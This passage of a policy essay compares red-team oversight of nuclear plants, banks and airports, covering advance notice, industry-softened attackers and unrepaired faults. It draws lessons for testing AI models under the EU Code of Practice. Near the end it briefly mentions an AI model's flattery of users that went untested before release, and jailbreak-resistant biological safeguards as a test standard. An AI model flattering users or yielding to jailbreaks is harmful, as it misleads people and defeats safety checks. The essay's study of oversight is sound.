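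NRC staff have described the procedure. Inspectors first spend a week at the plant, studying its defences and playing through attacks on a model of the site. They write the scenarios with help from serving special operations soldiers. Over the next two weeks the mock attackers rehearse, and the plant can object to anything it considers unrealistic. In the attack that follows, lasers on the weapons register hits. One group of guards fights the attackers while another protects the real plant. The attackers try to reach a "target set", a combination of equipment whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or drain the pool that holds spent fuel.

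According to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, the guards protected the target set in 30 of the 33 exercises in 2025 (rated "effective"). The attackers destroyed part of the target set in one exercise ("marginal") and all of it in two ("ineffective"). From 2018 to 2025 there were eight ineffective exercises, with no more than two in any year.

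After a failure, the plant must fix the problem, and inspectors stay on site until it has done so or has put a temporary measure in place. The penalty is light. The NRC rated all eight failures "green", its lowest level of significance, even though the attackers could have caused a meltdown had the attacks been real. A green rating means no further action once the plant has fixed the problem.

Auditors from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, watched one nuclear plant go through a test, repairs and a retest. GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) reports that mock attackers got into the plant's protected area in all three exercises and reached their targets in two, although it was unclear whether the guards had already "killed" them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission made the plant install more equipment immediately and ordered a second inspection. Over the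 next six months the owner spent $37 million, raising guard posts to give a better view, demolishing buildings that could have hidden attackers, and putting more guards and cameras inside. The plant then passed the second inspection.

### Advance notice and easier attackers

Plants did much worse in the 1990s. Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001*, reports that 27 of the 57 plants tested by 1998 failed (47%), and estimates that 5% to 10% of plants have failed each year since 2005. Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which has long criticized the NRC.

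Failures fell even though the tests became harder, which is good evidence that defences improved. Before 2001 the mock attackers were often off-duty guards or plant managers carrying rubber guns. Afterwards the NRC assumed a larger attacking force and set training standards for it. The tests were probably only part of the reason for the improvement. The NRC also ordered specific upgrades after the attacks of September 2001, and by the industry's own count its plants had spent more than $1.2 billion on security by 2006. No terrorist attack on an American plant has tested the new defences outside an exercise.

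The early results also made plants look safer than they were. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2003) reviewed the reports on 80 tests and found that plants had received up to 12 months' notice. At least 45 had used the time to give their guards more training or to add guards, barriers or defensive positions. Of these, 22% lost to the attackers at least once, compared with 54% of the 35 that relied on their normal defences. An NRC official told the auditors that the reports understated how often plants made such preparations, and that in 52 of the first 55 tests plants had used more guards than their security plans required, on average 80% more. Plants could return to their usual numbers after the test.

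The plants that prepared may already have been better run, so the gap is not an exact measure of the effect of preparation. Still, many of these tests examined defences that the plants did not normally have. In November 2000 the NRC stopped letting plants add guards or barriers for a test. The Energy Department, which tests its own nuclear sites, instead let sites strengthen their defences beforehand but made them keep the improvements, and sent inspectors back to check.

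By 2006 the NRC had cut the notice to 8–12 weeks. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections* says some notice is necessary for safety and for assembling two sets of guards. That is reasonable, but guards could also learn about an exercise in other ways. During a safety check before one exercise, GAO saw an employee make motions that may have revealed the attackers' targets.

The NRC could also be pressured into making the attacks easier. The official in charge of the early tests told GAO that the NRC had held back some of the attackers' capabilities because using them would have produced too many failures and might have ended the programme. When the NRC revised its official description of the threat in 2003, its staff dropped certain weapons after the industry objected, and the commissioners removed two more that the staff considered plausible. NRC officials attributed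 the staff's changes to further analysis, but GAO found that the intelligence had not changed. A rising pass rate is therefore hard for outsiders to interpret unless they know whether the attackers stayed as strong.

The industry also helps supply the mock attackers. An NRC inquiry examined the use of Wackenhut, a security company that provided mock attackers while guarding about half of the country's plants. More recently, the NRC has used two teams, one managed by the industry's lobby group and the other by two plant owners. NRC inspectors and military advisers supervise both teams.

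### The changes of 2026

In April 2026 the NRC's commissioners decided that, after the current three-year cycle, the NRC will stop running the attacks and only observe an exercise that the plant conducts itself (Safford 2026, *Staff Requirements*). This went further than the staff's proposals in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (King 2026), which the commissioners also accepted. The staff had proposed dropping the labels "effective" and "ineffective", no longer treating a lost exercise as a violation in itself, and having plants write the detailed scenarios using targets and routes chosen by the NRC.

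Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, argued in Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) that plant operators know their own buildings best and could make the scenarios more realistic. Without a verdict, Groom said, both sides would focus on learning. This argument has some merit, and it is also a reason to keep red teams separate from audits. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026), the new security inspections as a whole will need about half the resources.

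Lyman considers the handover legally dubious because Congress told the NRC to conduct the evaluations. He also points out that the staff had not offered the handover as an option. King acknowledged that even the staff's milder proposal might raise doubts about independence and accountability. The staff also planned to limit how many of the official threat's features a scenario could combine, using a scoring method that the industry would write. Without the labels, future reports to Congress will no longer count failures, so the public will find it much harder to tell whether the new system works.

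NRC staff reported that exercises were finding fewer weaknesses than before but still revealed some that nobody could see in a plant's written plans. This is a strong argument for continuing the exercises, but the plants' behaviour in the 1990s is a reason for caution about letting plants run the exercises themselves.

### Simulated attacks on banks

British regulators have tested large financial firms since 2014 under a scheme called CBEST. It uses "threat-led penetration testing", in which testers copy the methods of criminals or hostile states likely to attack the firm. The European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required firms selected by supervisors to undergo such tests, normally at least every three years.

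Suppose a financial supervisor selects a large bank for a test. A few people at the bank plan the test with the supervisor and keep it secret from the bank's security staff. An outside intelligence company studies who might attack the bank and how. It might report that a gang steals employees' passwords to reach payment systems. The testers base a scenario on this and spend at least 12 weeks attacking the bank's live systems. The planners can stop the attack if it might disrupt real payments.

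Afterwards the testers and the security staff review the attack together, and the bank gives its supervisor a plan for fixing the weaknesses. The supervisor then attests that the bank followed the rules for the test, so that authorities in other EU countries can accept the test. There is no pass mark, so a bank can receive the attestation even if the testers reached its payment system.

The bank's defenders don't know about the test, so they work as they would in any other week. This deals with the problem of advance notice better than the nuclear tests did. A bank can also be candid with its supervisor because a bad result does not count as a failure. But this means there is no failure rate to show whether banks are improving.

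The main public evidence is the yearly review of CBEST findings. Regulators used to share the results only with the firms that took part, according to Linklaters' *Cyber focus UK regulators publish 2023 CBEST findings*. The review for 2025 came out in January 2026. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* highlights slow or incomplete installation of software fixes and weak control over who can log in to which systems. The regulators wrote that their findings "continue to highlight gaps in firms' foundational cyber defenses".

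The same review, the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic*, calls CBEST "a highly effective regulatory assessment tool". This is compatible with the same weaknesses recurring, because each review covers recent tests. A recurring weakness may belong to a different firm each time, and the firms tested earlier may have fixed theirs. But firms should not need an elaborate simulated attack to discover a problem as familiar as poor control of passwords and software updates. After more than ten years of CBEST, some large firms evidently still do not look for it before they are tested. CBEST finds weaknesses at the firms it tests, but the published reviews do not show that the financial system as a whole has become harder to attack.

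### Undercover tests at airports

Aviation security is the clearest case of testers finding faults that nobody repaired. Congressional auditors reported that screeners missed 13% of the test objects the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sent through checkpoints in 1978 and 20% in 1987. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, the FAA set up a red team to test airports undercover.

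Bogdan Dzakovic, one of the leaders of the FAA's red team, told the 9/11 Commission in 2003 that the team had got past security up to 90% of the time. He said that the FAA told the team not to write up some of its findings and not to return to airports with especially bad results, and that it began to warn airports before the tests. An official investigation of his complaint concluded that the FAA had grossly mismanaged the red team and endangered the public, but did not uphold every part of his account.

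The evidence does not show that the FAA could have prevented the attacks of September 2001 by listening to its red team. The red team had shown that checkpoints failed to enforce the rules, but the rules were also inadequate, because they allowed passengers to carry knives with blades shorter than four inches. The hijackers could have taken small knives past even a perfectly alert screener.

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), a new federal agency, took over passenger screening in 2002. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers from its parent department had got mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. The government replaced the TSA's acting head and retrained screeners across the country. Two years later, ABC News reported that screeners had failed about 80% of new tests.

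The testers used different objects and methods, and 70 attempts are a small sample of what happens at hundreds of airports, so these percentages do not form a trend. Still, they give no sign of lasting improvement, and in 2019 congressional auditors found a likely reason. The TSA had created a process in 2015 for dealing with serious weaknesses that its own undercover testers found. By September 2018, it had not formally resolved any of the nine they had submitted, though it may have made partial repairs. In some cases, the agency had taken up to seven months just to decide which office should start work.

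### How AI rules compare

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to these regimes among the AI rules now in force.

| Feature | Nuclear plants, until 2025 | EU banks under DORA | American airports | AI developers under the EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined adversary | One official threat for all plants | A separate threat profile for each bank | Testers choose what to smuggle and how | Four listed risks, but no standard attacker |
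| Qualified testers | A trained mock force, with military advisers | Outside specialists, or in-house testers under conditions | Government employees | People with relevant expertise, usually including outsiders |
| Pass standard | Guards protect the target set | None | Screeners find the object | The developer sets its own |
| Compulsory repair | Yes | Yes, under a plan sent to the supervisor | Left to the agency | If the developer judges the risk unacceptable |
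| Retest | Within three years, or sooner if the NRC orders it | Normally within three years | No fixed date | The developer repeats its assessment after adding protections |

Airport testing had a clear standard for failure but little pressure to fix the problems it found, and it has the worst record. The nuclear regime had all five features and has the best record. Three fields are too few to show which feature made the difference, and they also differ in other ways: a nuclear plant has a few entrances and its own trained guards, while airport screeners have seconds to examine each of millions of bags. As written, the Code is weakest on the pass standard and compulsory repair because both depend on what risk the developer considers acceptable, and American state laws leave even more to the developer.

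AI regulators would need to tie tests to releases and major changes to safeguards, rather than copy the nuclear system's three-year schedule. A reactor building stays much the same for decades, so a test result from 2025 still partly applies in 2027. But an AI developer may replace its model several times in a year, so a test every three years would miss most of the models the public uses.

A harder problem is that AI has no agreed list of threats. The NRC can define a target set because engineers know which equipment keeps a reactor cool. A chatbot can do harm in many unrelated ways, and a list written in early 2025 might well have left out flattery, which OpenAI did not test for before its GPT-4o update. Official lists also tend to lag behind events. The NRC added vehicle bombs to the threats that plants must defend against only after a bombing at the World Trade Center and an incident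 in which an intruder drove a car into a nuclear plant, both in 1993.

A regulator could, though, define an attacker for a single well-understood risk. It might require a model's biological safeguards to withstand a graduate student with a month, a few thousand dollars and every published jailbreak. The regulator would have to update this description often, and developers would probably lobby for a less capable attacker, as the nuclear industry did.

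A regulator could require repair and retesting whenever a tester breaks a safeguard, because neither depends on a complete list of threats. It could also adopt the Energy Department's rule about preparation, so that a developer that assigned extra staff to watch for misuse during testing would have to keep them on afterward.
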